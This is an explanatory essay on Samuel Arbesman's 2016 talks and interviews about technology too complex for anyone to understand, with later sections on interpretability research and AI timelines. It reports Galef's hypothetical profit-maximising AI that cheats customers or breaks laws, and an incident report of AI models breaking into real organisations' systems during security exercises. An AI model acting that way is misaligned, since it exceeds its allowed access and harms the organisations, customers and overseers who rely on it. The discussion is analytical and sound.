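# Samuel Arbesman's talks and interviews on technology that nobody fully understands

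## Who Arbesman is and the argument brought to audiences

Samuel Arbesman is an American complexity scientist and author, best known for arguing that many ordinary technologies have become too complex for anyone to fully understand, including the people who build them. A complex system, such as a living cell, has many different parts whose interactions produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Arbesman argues that cars, tax software, stock exchanges and airline computer systems have become complex in much the same way, and that although they work most of the time, nobody knows completely how. He presented this argument to the public in *Overcomplicated* (2016) and in the accompanying talks and interviews, and returned to related questions about code and AI while promoting *The Magic of Code* (2025).

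### Career and the post at Lux

Arbesman trained in both biology and computing, and it shows in his argument. Lux Capital's *Samuel Arbesman*, a profile on the website of the venture capital firm he advises, lists a first degree in computer science and biology from Brandeis University, a doctorate in computational biology from Cornell, and earlier posts at Harvard Medical School and the Kauffman Foundation. He now also teaches at Case Western Reserve University's management school. He has written three books, which Foresight Institute's *Sam Arbesman* dates to 2012 (*The Half-Life of Facts*, about how knowledge goes out of date), 2016 (*Overcomplicated*), and 2025 (*The Magic of Code*).

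Arbesman was Scientist in Residence at Lux Capital for nearly eleven years, including during the 2016 tour, and is now a venture partner there. Lux makes its money by investing in young science and technology companies. Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* carries a January 2026 headline about a $1.5 billion fund for new science and defence. The hopeful parts of what follows therefore come from an adviser to a technology investor, who has an obvious reason to conclude that people should learn to live with machines they can't fully understand rather than build fewer of them. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and his diagnosis that experts can't completely explain their own products would do little to help sell them.

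### The 2016 tour

The publicity for *Overcomplicated* ran from July to late November 2016. It included an interview with Julia Galef, then host of the podcast Rationally Speaking, a written question session on the forum Reddit, and a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 23 August, Arbesman (2016) gave a talk, *Technology at the Limits of Comprehension*, to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He spoke about how people can live and thrive with technologies they don't understand. He then appeared on a 27-minute episode of Point of Inquiry, a podcast on science and secularism, on 7 November. On 28 November he was on The Knowledge Project, Shane Parrish's podcast about learning and decision-making, where he and Parrish discussed reading habits and the definition of success before complexity. Farnam Street's *Samuel Arbesman*,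 the show's page for the episode, lists the difference between "physics thinking" and "biological thinking" among the highlights.

The publicity for Arbesman's book and interviews was more dramatic than his argument. Penguin Random House, on its page for *Overcomplicated*, told readers to "abandon our need for governing principles and rules and accept the chaos". The Point of Inquiry blurb, carried by Metacast's *Comprehending the Incomprehensible* (2016), attributed the problem to technology expanding too quickly for human intellects to keep up. Arbesman's own explanations rely very little on speed, and on The Knowledge Project he recommended keeping the general principles and adding something to them.

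### How a system outgrows its makers

In *Science AMA Series*, an archived Reddit session, Arbesman (2016) explained how people can build technology that nobody understands. He said that hardly any large technology is the work of a single person at a single time, and he drew from this two causes of the lack of understanding.

One is accretion, the growth of a system by adding features and repairs to old parts instead of starting afresh. Arbesman's example was the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, which was still running systems from the 1960s. It's easy to see how this happens. A program works, the tax law changes, and adding a piece costs less than rewriting the whole. The new piece then relies on whatever the old one does, quirks included. After some decades of this the people who truly understood the oldest parts "might be long retired, or even dead", and any engineer who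 wants to replace those parts has to guess what else relies on them. Simplifying the system is the natural remedy, but The Wall Street Journal's *The Rise of the Kluges*, a review of the book, described that as next to impossible once a system is in place. (A kluge is a clumsy contraption that nonetheless works.)

The other cause is specialisation. Engineers cope with large systems through abstraction, which hides the details of one layer so that other people can build on it without knowing them. Someone writing a web page doesn't need to know how the network cable carries a signal. Elsewhere in the same session, Arbesman ranked abstraction among the most important ideas in engineering. The trouble starts when the layers turn out not to be separate. An engineer tracing a fault in one component finds that it comes from another that looked unrelated, and needs knowledge from a field he or she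 never studied. One specialty is then not enough to understand the system, and nobody can master all of them. The strength of the argument depends largely on how often this happens, because if abstractions held perfectly, a system of any size would pose no problem for the people working on each piece. Arbesman said it happens "in many cases" but gave no figure.

Interconnection makes both causes worse, because effects in a tightly linked system can be far out of proportion to their triggers. *Risk, Resilience, and Technological Complexity*, Arbesman's (2017) slides for a talk on risk, includes the heading "Robust Yet Fragile". Complexity scientists use this phrase for systems that withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but break badly under unexpected ones. In the slides, Arbesman also quotes the journalist Quinn Norton on an ordinary Windows desktop computer: "no one person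 on Earth really knows what all of it is doing".

Systems are also complicated because they must handle edge cases, which are rare or awkward situations. In the Galef interview, Arbesman gave the example of a calendar program. Most years have 365 days, but every fourth year has 366, except for most of the years that end a century. Time zones don't all differ by whole hours. Where clocks change for daylight saving, one day in spring has 23 hours and one in autumn has 25, so one clock time never occurs and another occurs twice. Countries also change their clocks on different dates, so a weekly call between London and New York shifts by an hour for a few weeks a year. Each of these exceptions needs its own code. Unlike accretion, edge cases remain a problem even when programmers start afresh. A new calendar program would need all the same exceptions, because they come from the calendar itself.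 Leaving them out would make the program easier to understand but also incorrect.

*Tech’s Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (Arbesman, 2016), an extract from the book in The Daily Beast, opens with the events of 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and The Wall Street Journal's website went down. People on Twitter suspected a cyberattack. Arbesman thought the more likely cause was "a lot of buggy software that no one fully grasped", and warned of more days when systems crash in "inexplicable glitches".

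"Inexplicable" is too strong for at least one of the three. *Why People Feel Alone in An Age of Entanglement* (Low, 2016) reposted an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, who had interviewed Arbesman that summer. According to LaFrance, United eventually traced its failure to a router problem that degraded the network connections of several key applications. The engineers could therefore explain the failure afterwards, though they had not foreseen it. The case does support a narrower worry that LaFrance also raised, that correcting one cause gives no protection against the next. United had halted flights a month earlier over a different fault.

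In the same extract, Arbesman told a story from 1977 as a warning. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon visited a particle accelerator in Strasbourg, asked whether anyone understood the entire machine, and was told that "no one understands this machine completely". The story also suggests that this lack of understanding is older than the software Arbesman mostly blames for it, though he argued that computers, with millions of lines of code in a single program, have since pushed complexity past a tipping point.

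### The Entanglement

Arbesman calls the resulting situation the Entanglement, a term from the computer scientist Danny Hillis. In the 2016 RealClearBooks interview *Technology is Too Complicated*, he described it as a web of interconnected systems that are sometimes completely inexplicable, and quoted Hillis's remark that each expert knows a piece of the puzzle but "the big picture is too ...".

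Hillis meant something broader by "entanglement". His 2016 essay, which the Long Now Foundation republished as *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, is a short history of modern thought. During the Enlightenment, people learned that nature follows laws and used them to predict and control it. Digital computers were the high point of this approach because they work purely by cause and effect. Programmers then used computers to build things whose behaviour they couldn't predict. Over the same period, corporations and governments grew beyond any individual's understanding, and Hillis expected machines that learn and evolve to make the loss of understanding complete. People now bargain with what they have made, roughly as they once did with nature.

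In the essay, Hillis describes early experiments on the Connection Machine, a parallel computer, in which simulated walking machines evolved through repeated mutation and selection. Some of them exploited an obscure rounding error in the computer's arithmetic hardware that the programmers didn't know about. Nobody had designed the trick, so there was nobody to ask about it. Arbesman made the related point that technologies produced through evolution or machine learning have little reason to fit the way people think. But he mostly borrowed Hillis's points about interconnection and lost understanding, and left out the history of the Enlightenment.

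### Physics thinking and biological thinking

If complete understanding is out of reach, the practical question is what kind of partial understanding to seek. Arbesman distinguished two ways of studying a system. One, which he called physics thinking, explains a system by a few general rules that leave out the details. Its model is Newton, whose equations of motion and gravity cover both a falling apple and an orbiting moon. The same equations can cover both because nearly everything about the apple, including its colour, its taste and the tree it came from, makes no difference to how it falls.

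Biological thinking means learning a system through its details, exceptions and failures, as a naturalist would. In biology the explanation often lies in the details, because evolution modifies whatever is already there and leaves behind oddities that no general law predicts. Arbesman applies this approach to technology because technological systems can resemble living ones. *#15 Samuel Arbesman* (2016), Podcasts Distilled's summary of the Knowledge Project episode, quotes him as saying that a system that has "accreted bits and pieces" over time has a messy, organic feel, and that "if it looks biological", then perhaps engineers can learn from how biologists work.

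Biologists sometimes break organisms on purpose. They cause mutations, for instance with radiation or chemicals, and look at what goes wrong. If flies with a damaged gene grow up without eyes, that gene has something to do with making eyes, and the researcher has learned this without a theory of the whole fly.

Arbesman's example of the same method in software was Chaos Monkey, a program that Netflix uses to switch off parts of its own running system at random. Viewers notice nothing if the rest of the system compensates for the missing part. If films stop loading, the engineers discover a dependency they didn't know about, at a time when they are already watching for trouble.

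Deliberately switching off servers is probably the most persuasive part of the argument, because it turns a loose analogy with mutation into a procedure that a company can run. But it is a crude mutation, and it mainly tests whether the service survives the loss of a part. It would do little to expose a program that keeps running but gives wrong answers, such as a calendar that is an hour off for three weeks in March.

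Biological thinking also involves choosing a level of detail rather than collecting every detail. A passage from the book, reproduced in LaFrance's article, gives the examples of looking at the enzymes in a cell or the organs of the body, and at the binary signals in a circuit or the overall shape of a program. Arbesman gave no rule for choosing. According to Podcasts Distilled, he advised on The Knowledge Project that people hold several models at once, including physics thinking, so that one covers the blind spots of another.

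### Fear, worship and humility

Arbesman also complained that people faced with a machine they can't understand tend towards one of two extremes. Some are afraid, and he pointed to articles about killer machines, superintelligent computers and whether self-driving cars will hit jaywalkers. A milder form of this fear is the distaste people feel for an inscrutable recommendation from Amazon or Netflix. Others come close to worship, talking about Google's "brain" as if it were magical or feeling in a data centre what they might feel in a cathedral.

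Arbesman thought that experts were prone to both fear and worship of technology, and that both stop people from "confronting our technological systems as they actually are". Frightened people avoid the machine and worshippers see nothing in it to question, so neither group examines how it works. Arbesman thought that if they did, they would find a flawed system that people built in stages, with no "perfect, infinite mind" behind it. He told LaFrance that calling everything magical is too easy and an "abdication of responsibility". In his essay, Hillis asks whether people should fear the new relationship with technology or embrace it, and answers that they should do both. Arbesman thought they should do neither, but the two men disagree less than this suggests, since Hillis also expected mistakes and thought that people remain responsible for them.

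Arbesman argued instead for technological humility, which means accepting from the outset that understanding will stay partial while still trying to improve it. "There are natural limits to what the human mind can understand," he said on The Knowledge Project, and he thought the past century or two of scientific success had made people forget this. The effort to improve understanding keeps humility from turning into resignation. He saw understanding as growing in rounds, though he told LaFrance that most people treat it as all or nothing. Someone who half understands a system can still improve it. A bug then shows where they were wrong, and they begin the next attempt understanding the system slightly better.

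Arbesman advised ordinary users to expect bugs, tinker with their devices, and try now and then to glimpse what is going on underneath, for instance by typing commands instead of clicking on icons. Podcasts Distilled lists watching progress bars as another way to do this, which is an odd choice. LaFrance's article describes the progress bar as a device for soothing people during an installation, and it shows them almost nothing about which files are going where. The advice to managers had more substance. They should avoid making big changes quickly, because even a small change to a tightly connected system can have large effects, and a simulation can give them some feel for how the system responds before they change the real one.

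LaFrance, who was sympathetic, conceded that more individual curiosity won't prevent the next airline outage, and hoped instead for a slower change in the culture. LaFrance seems right about tinkering. Using Chaos Monkey and being cautious about sudden changes could reduce failures more directly, but this advice is for people who run the systems, and most of Arbesman's audience in 2016 only used them.

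## Julia Galef's challenges in 2016

In September 2016 Julia Galef interviewed Arbesman for episode 167 of Rationally Speaking, a podcast about reasoning and science. She raised several objections, and he made concessions on two, accepting that unintended consequences are a large part of what people fear from AI and that curious users don't by themselves make technology safer.

### How strong the claim is

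Galef distinguished four meanings of the claim that nobody understands a technology. The weakest is that its users don't understand it, just as most people don't understand their refrigerators. The second is that no one, including its engineers, understands all of it. The third is that no human could understand all of it, however long they studied it. The strongest is that no mind could, however capable.

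The differences matter because they call for different remedies. If no engineer currently knows the whole system, a company can write better documentation or pay someone to spend a few years learning it. If no human could ever know it, that money is partly wasted, and the company should plan to work with a system that nobody fully understands. If no mind could know it, waiting for more intelligent machines to explain it won't help.

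Arbesman mostly claimed that no one fully understands these systems and that no human could. The blurb for the Rationally Speaking podcast episode, *Why technology is becoming too complex*, also calls technology too complicated "for any human at all". He made the most extreme claim only about tracing every path through a large program.

Accretion and specialisation are good evidence that no one understands the whole, but weaker evidence that no one could, since a retired programmer once had the missing knowledge. The size of the largest programs is stronger evidence for that. Reading ten million lines of code at one line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take about thirteen years, and by then other engineers would have rewritten many of them. So Arbesman is probably right that no human could understand the largest programs completely. But complete understanding is a very high standard.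 An engineer who knows what each main part is for, and can find the faulty lines within an hour, understands the program well enough for most purposes.

An invented example, not from the interview, shows the arithmetic behind the claim about paths. A program asks 300 yes/no questions and does one thing for yes and another for no. If the answers are independent, the program has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer that followed a billion billion paths every second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds to follow them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Three hundred branches is very few for commercial software.

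People may still be able to understand the program. Suppose each yes adds one to a running count, each no adds nothing, and a programmer wants to be certain that the count never goes above 300. The count starts at zero and each question raises it by at most one, so after *k* questions it is at most *k*, and after all 300 it is at most 300. This proof covers all 2 × 10⁹⁰ paths, but the programmer had to consider only two cases, yes and no.

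Programmers call a statement like "after *k* questions the count is at most *k*" an invariant. Invariants are a basic tool of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, explain that engineers want such proofs because digital hardware has become so reliable that software is now the weak point.

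The invented program is unusually easy because all its branches do the same thing. In tax software that has grown for fifty years, the answer to question 12 might change the meaning of question 190, and there may be no short invariant to find. A proof also covers only what is in the specification. If the specification of a calendar program leaves out half-hour time zones, a programmer can prove the program correct even though it gives users in India the wrong meeting times.

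In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This is a better argument than counting paths for limits on any mind that works by a fixed procedure. But it only rules out a method that works on all programs, and we can conclude little from it about whether someone could understand one particular airline's booking system. The most extreme of Galef's four claims is true of listing paths, which is all Arbesman applied it to. Showing that it is also true of understanding would therefore require a different argument.

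### Whether complexity is a danger or a protection

Galef also questioned whether complexity is as bad as Arbesman suggested. She brought up cases in which planners had replaced a messy arrangement that worked with an orderly one that failed. German forestry is a standard example. From the late eighteenth century, foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first crop did well, but later ones did worse, in part because the foresters had also cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, not realizing that these kept the soil fertile.

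If that is typical, an old and complicated system may contain solutions to problems that everyone has forgotten, and the danger comes from people who want to tidy it up. Arbesman's own calendar example supports this, since every ugly exception in the code is there for a reason.

On the other hand, interconnection carries a danger, and the interview's example was Uber's use of Google Maps. A taxi company that builds on another company's maps doesn't have to map the world itself, and probably gets better maps than it could have made. But it can also fail in a way that no taxi company could before. If the maps go wrong, drivers in many cities can get lost at once, and Uber's engineers can't repair a service that belongs to Google.

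Arbesman replied that complex systems are "robust yet fragile", so he and Galef could both be right. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle introduced the idea in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998) and used the phrase itself in *Complexity and robustness* (2002).

The 1998 paper is about a toy forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each square either holds a tree or is bare. A spark then lands somewhere. If it lands on a bare square, nothing happens. If it lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield *Y* is the average density of trees left standing afterwards:

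*Y* = *ρ* − ⟨*f*⟩

Here *ρ* is the fraction of squares planted and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average fraction burnt.

When Carlson and Doyle planted the trees at random, the yield rose with the number of trees only up to a point. Once trees cover roughly 59 per cent of a large grid, they start to link up into one huge cluster, so a single spark can burn most of the forest and extra trees lower the yield. Carlson and Doyle then designed a forest by adding trees one at a time, always on the square that most increased the expected yield, given where sparks tended to fall. This produced compact stands of trees with lines of bare squares between them as firebreaks, and yields above 0.9, far higher than random planting achieved. The firebreaks were densest where sparks were common, and the procedure left large unbroken stands where sparks were rare, because protecting them wasn't worth the lost timber.

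The designed forest does much better than the random one against the fires it was designed for, but it has two new weaknesses. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next stand. If sparks start falling evenly over the grid, they often hit the big unprotected stands, and so large fires become more common than small ones. Neither change makes much difference to a forest planted at random.

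Carlson and Doyle warned that their model was "at best remotely connected with forest management", but they thought that real systems had the same features. In their view, a computer network can withstand the loss of a router or a cable and is extremely sensitive to bugs in its software. (The 2015 failure at United Airlines, which came from a router, suggests that the first half isn't guaranteed.)

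The model supports Arbesman's reply but not quite his explanation of the problem, which he mostly blames on accretion. The toy forest is fragile because someone tuned it very well to a known hazard, and it would be just as fragile if its makers had designed it from scratch. This helps explain Galef's failed plans, since the German plantations were tuned for timber. But messy systems can be fragile for the same reason. Carlson and Doyle thought natural selection tunes organisms in a similar way, and a system that has survived decades of repairs has adapted to the hazards of those decades.

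Alderson and Doyle went further and argued that robustness is the main reason for complexity. A system usually needs only a small part of its machinery to work under ideal conditions, and most of the rest is there to cope with faults, growth and bad weather. The added machinery can fail in new ways, so engineers add more to deal with those failures, and the cycle repeats. Alderson and Doyle also defined robustness in a way that makes Galef's question easier to handle. A property of a system is robust if it stays the same under a particular set of disturbances. Calling a whole system "robust" or "fragile" is therefore incomplete without naming the property and the disturbances.

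To show how much damage a software bug can do, Alderson and Doyle cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight. Its main flight computer crashed shortly after launch, and control switched to the backup, which ran the same software and had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The backup would have protected the rocket from a broken part, but not from a bug that both computers shared. The fault came from leftover Ariane 4 code that the new rocket didn't need at that stage of the flight.

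The rocket and the toy forest show how hard it is to decide from the phrase "robust yet fragile" alone whether a particular piece of complexity should stay. Deleting the leftover code would have made the rocket simpler and safer, but planting over a firebreak makes the forest more dangerous even though it is simpler. An engineer simplifying an old system has to know which effect the change will have, and, if Arbesman is right, the people who knew have often retired. His advice to make changes slowly is sensible here, and so is trying them in a simulation first.

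### Unintended consequences and hostile AI

Arbesman wanted to distinguish the unintended consequences of complicated technology from the hostile AI that people fear. Galef doubted that they were different. Her example was an AI told to maximise profit. That goal leaves out nearly everything else its owners care about, so if cheating customers or breaking the law raises profits, a sufficiently capable system has a reason to do it. The owners would be horrified by the result, even though the system was pursuing the goal they gave it and needn't hate anyone.

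Arbesman conceded that this, too, is a case of unintended consequences. The concession matters because he had treated articles about killer machines and superintelligent computers as examples of unhelpful fear. If the serious version of that fear is about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too well, it belongs with his warnings about bugs. The disagreement is then about how capable such machines will become and how much damage they could do, and a general warning against fear doesn't help settle either question.

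The interview also touched on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had released on Twitter that March. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and explained that Tay had posted offensive messages after a group of users launched a coordinated attack within the first 24 hours. All the hostility in the episode came from people. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted a "critical oversight" about this one, much like the toy forest that had firebreaks everywhere except where the spark fell.

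Arbesman preferred to focus on systems that already exist. This is reasonable, because engineers can examine the failures of existing systems but can only argue about those of future ones. But his method relies on learning from failures, and Galef's example raises the question of what happens when the first failure is very damaging.

The method worked tolerably well with Tay. Microsoft wrote that it couldn't predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and the harm was limited to a day of offensive messages and some embarrassment. The Ariane 5 failure destroyed a rocket, but engineers could study the wreckage and build another. That won't be true of every failure. A profit-maximising system that controlled a large part of an economy might do damage that nobody could reverse. Causing small failures deliberately, as Netflix does with Chaos Monkey, is a partial answer, but it mostly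 tests for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

A case from a decade after the interview gives some support to both Galef and Arbesman. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots" and added new tests, much as Arbesman would recommend. But its earlier tests had given no warning, it did not find an incident from January until August, and it had to withdraw its first explanation, which treated the break-ins as closer to operational errors. Learning from failure therefore depends on noticing the failure and diagnosing it correctly, as well as on surviving it.

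### Whether curious users make technology safer

Galef's most practical objection was to Arbesman's advice for ordinary users. He wanted them to take an interest in what lies under the surface, for instance by watching progress bars or using a command line. She asked how this would reduce the risks he had described. LaFrance had already conceded that it wouldn't prevent the next airline outage, which will start in a network that ordinary users can't access.

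Arbesman conceded the point. He argued instead for a more modest benefit, that people who know a little about how technology works have more realistic expectations of it and a better sense of its trade-offs.

Realistic expectations are useful. A traveller who assumes that the airline's computers will occasionally fail prints the boarding pass and doesn't book the last flight before a wedding. These precautions reduce the harm a failure does, though they don't make one less likely. The benefits add up if enough people do this.

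The argument about trade-offs is more promising, as Carlson and Doyle's forest example illustrates. They pointed out that engineers often protect themselves by accepting less than the highest possible yield. A forester who plants fewer trees and leaves wider firebreaks loses some timber every year, but a stray tree or an unusual spark does less harm. An airline can similarly keep spare aircraft and a slower, separate backup system. Passengers pay for these through higher fares and get no benefit on a normal day. If they regard all slack as waste, they will choose the cheaper airline, and the more cautious one will lose business. Public understanding could therefore reduce risk after all, by making customers and voters more willing to pay for slack.

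But this is very different from progress bars. Passengers would need to know what a backup costs and how often airlines have needed one, and they would learn more about that from a decent newspaper report on the last outage than from a command line.

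## Questions from the public, investors and reviewers in 2016

Two months before the Galef interview, Reddit users asked Arbesman whether his claim could be literally true. One was "confused how a technology could be developed if nobody knew how it worked", which Arbesman attributed to specialisation and accretion. Another asked how anyone improves a technology that even its makers don't understand. Arbesman replied that engineers learn a little from each bug, and accepted that this way of working has unexpected consequences.

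Engineers may not come to understand a system better by fixing its bugs. They learn something from each repair, but the repair also changes the system, and experienced people leave. A team that fixes fifty bugs and adds a hundred features in a year may well understand less of its program in December than it did in January. The program can still get better for its users, so its improvement isn't good evidence that the team understands it better.

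### Toyota and useful complexity

When a reader asked for an example, Arbesman named machine learning and cars with millions of lines of code, and linked to a case study of Toyotas that had accelerated unexpectedly. He wrote in his book that experts "could not figure out exactly what had caused the error", a passage quoted in the newspaper review *Arbesman insightful, cautionary* (Hughey, 2016).

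The experts disagreed. NASA engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic flaw that could cause the dangerous accelerations. At a 2013 trial in Oklahoma, software specialists testified that the code had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change. An engineer who finds a wrong value in such a program may have to search all of it for the cause. But programmers had warned each other about global variables for decades, so at least some of this complexity was avoidable.

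Arbesman made a similar distinction when a reader asked whether complexity is ever good. He said that a self-driving car that handles more kinds of weather and odder pedestrians is safer, though also harder to understand. He was comfortable with this as long as engineers add the complexity intentionally and watch for unexpected consequences. Code for driving in snow meets that condition, but 10,000 global variables probably don't, and much of the complexity that builds up through accretion wouldn't either. He is therefore more critical of existing technology than his calm tone suggests.

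### The Flash Crash

Another reader asked whether computerised trading would bring more events like the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Arbesman thought it likely, because he expected "failures of comprehension" to show up in this way when many algorithms interact at speed. The reader also asked what this meant for people investing their own money, but Arbesman didn't answer that part. Asked whether venture capital, his own industry, was at risk too, he replied that it doesn't try to exploit tiny price changes.

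The official explanation of the crash supports him, because it shows that a rule anyone can understand had an effect in that market that nobody had foreseen. According to US regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that tracked a share index. The program was set to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers, so the program sold faster.

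An automatic safeguard steadied the futures market by pausing trading for five seconds, before anyone knew the cause of the instability. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account, and researchers have since disputed parts of it.

### What researchers can now trace inside a language model

One reader asked how science can go on when its models are too complex to interpret. Arbesman expected such models to become more common, and suspected that scientists had already found most of the laws that fit into simple equations. He recommended a "machine-human partnership", in which scientists accept less insight but still make progress because they can build the machines that produce the models. He also welcomed neural networks and evolved programs as ways to find designs no person would think of, but noted that solutions are easier to debug when people understand them.

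Arbesman said of machine learning that people understand the output and the general shape of the algorithm, but might never understand in full detail how the algorithm produces the output. Researchers have since begun to work out those details, with large language models as the test case. These AI systems learn from huge amounts of text to generate their own. A model turns words into numbers and passes them through layers of matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters. Training sets these parameters, so programmers don't choose them.

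Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and split each matrix *W* into a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + *U*₃*V*₃ᵀ + …

Each *V* picks out one pattern in the incoming numbers, and the matching *U* is what the piece adds to the outgoing numbers when that pattern is present. The aim is a set of pieces where only a few matter for any given text.

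To check which pieces matter, the researchers switch off the others and see whether the output changes. This test can mislead when pieces cancel each other out. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same number, switching off both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but switching off either one alone changes the result. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces to switch off, fully or partly, and train the decomposition to preserve the output even in that case.

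They traced how the model chooses a gendered pronoun such as "his" or "her" and how it closes brackets. They also changed its predictions about emotions by editing the parameters by hand. The editing is the best evidence of the three, since it's hard to change a mechanism predictably without understanding at least part of it. Arbesman would recognise the method, which resembles damaging a fly's gene to find out what it does.

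Size is the obvious limitation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 2,600 times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that explaining which pieces influenced which on a particular text is not the same as explaining the computation.

*Circuit Tracing* used a less direct method for larger models. It replaced parts of an 18-layer model with a more readable approximation and traced the steps in the substitute. This left out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, a process called attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an account of it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such approximations have a different mathematical form from the original, which makes them hard to relate to what the parameters do. Arbesman's "never" therefore still looks right for understanding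 large models in full detail, but researchers can see much more of the middle than he described in 2016.

People and machines now do some of this work together. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes a plain-language label for a group of components and another scores the label. Without the scoring, people would be relying on one opaque system's unchecked description of another. The scoring is an incomplete safeguard, because a label can fit every text in the test and fail on the next one.

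### A phone, and testing systems that learn

On 29 August 2016 Arbesman appeared on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast episode *It's Complicated* with Frank Chen and Steven Sinofsky. They discussed computer systems that are "almost grown" more than engineered. Chen ran the firm's research and deal team. Sinofsky, who had earlier led Microsoft's Windows division, was a "board partner", meaning he represented the firm on the boards of companies it invested in.

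One of their examples was how a phone works. Glasp's *It's Complicated* (2019), a summary of the recording, mentions the "cascade of technologies" involved. A tap on the glass changes an electrical signal, which software converts into a position, and the operating system passes that position to an app. The app may then send a request by radio to a mast, and from there through several companies' networks to a data centre. Arbesman's argument implies that nobody, including him, can explain all of this.

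The question helps people notice how little they can explain, but it is weak evidence for the larger claim, because most people also struggle to explain a zip, which some engineers understand completely. People can use a phone well while knowing almost none of the cascade. When a Reddit reader asked how to help an 88-year-old grandfather with a computer and a tablet, Arbesman suggested starting with one or two apps and making it clear that mistakes are fine.

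The podcast also covered whether anything could yet "test and verify the output of these systems". Glasp links the difficulty to the move from deterministic to probabilistic reasoning and uses self-driving cars as the example. A calendar program is fairly easy to test because the tester knows that 2100 should not have a 29 February. No list of right answers covers everything that can happen on a street, so testers of a car that learns have to measure how often it fails.

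This becomes very slow when failures are rare. If a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, and the miles are independent, it has a probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without one. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which works out at

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is at least that safe would take about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need nearly fourteen years to cover that distance. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the car learns something new.

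Simulated driving can shorten this, if the simulator is realistic enough. Engineers can also surround the learned part with ordinary code, such as a rule that brakes for any large object close ahead, and test the rule separately. Glasp's summary mentions combining the two kinds of reasoning, which seems sensible, although the rule depends on the sensors detecting the object.

### The Singularity, ten years later

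A Reddit reader asked Arbesman whether "The Singularity" is a thing. The term refers to a supposed point at which machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving themselves without human help. Arbesman joked that it was certainly a thing people argue about. He said it might happen, but slowly and "not for many decades", and admitted that this view was possibly emotional. He was much more concerned about the incomprehensible technology that already exists.

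His timescale has not held up well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

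Models do worse at work that needs judgement. In one of the new tasks that Newsroom America describes, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes similar judgement, so nobody can infer a date for the Singularity directly from the time horizon.

METR also tried to estimate how much AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. These estimates are much less solid than the time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic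 in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then used the estimate to predict what comes next. They all expect that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of their methods simply extend recent trends. One, a straight-line projection of research skill, puts the automated researcher before the end of 2027. Another, based on how much companies say AI helps their staff, puts it in mid-2028.

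Readers have good reason to be wary of these dates. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave a probability of under 4 per cent to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers, and the group doesn't yet know why. But the model underestimated the acceleration, and even if the forecasts are wrong by ten years, "many decades" would still look much too long.

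Arbesman's concern about technology that people already don't understand has held up better, but it is no longer an alternative to worrying about the Singularity. Experts now don't fully understand how quickly AI is improving AI. METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's confidential evidence on this, and both they and the company's researchers were still very unsure how to interpret much of it.

### The reviewers

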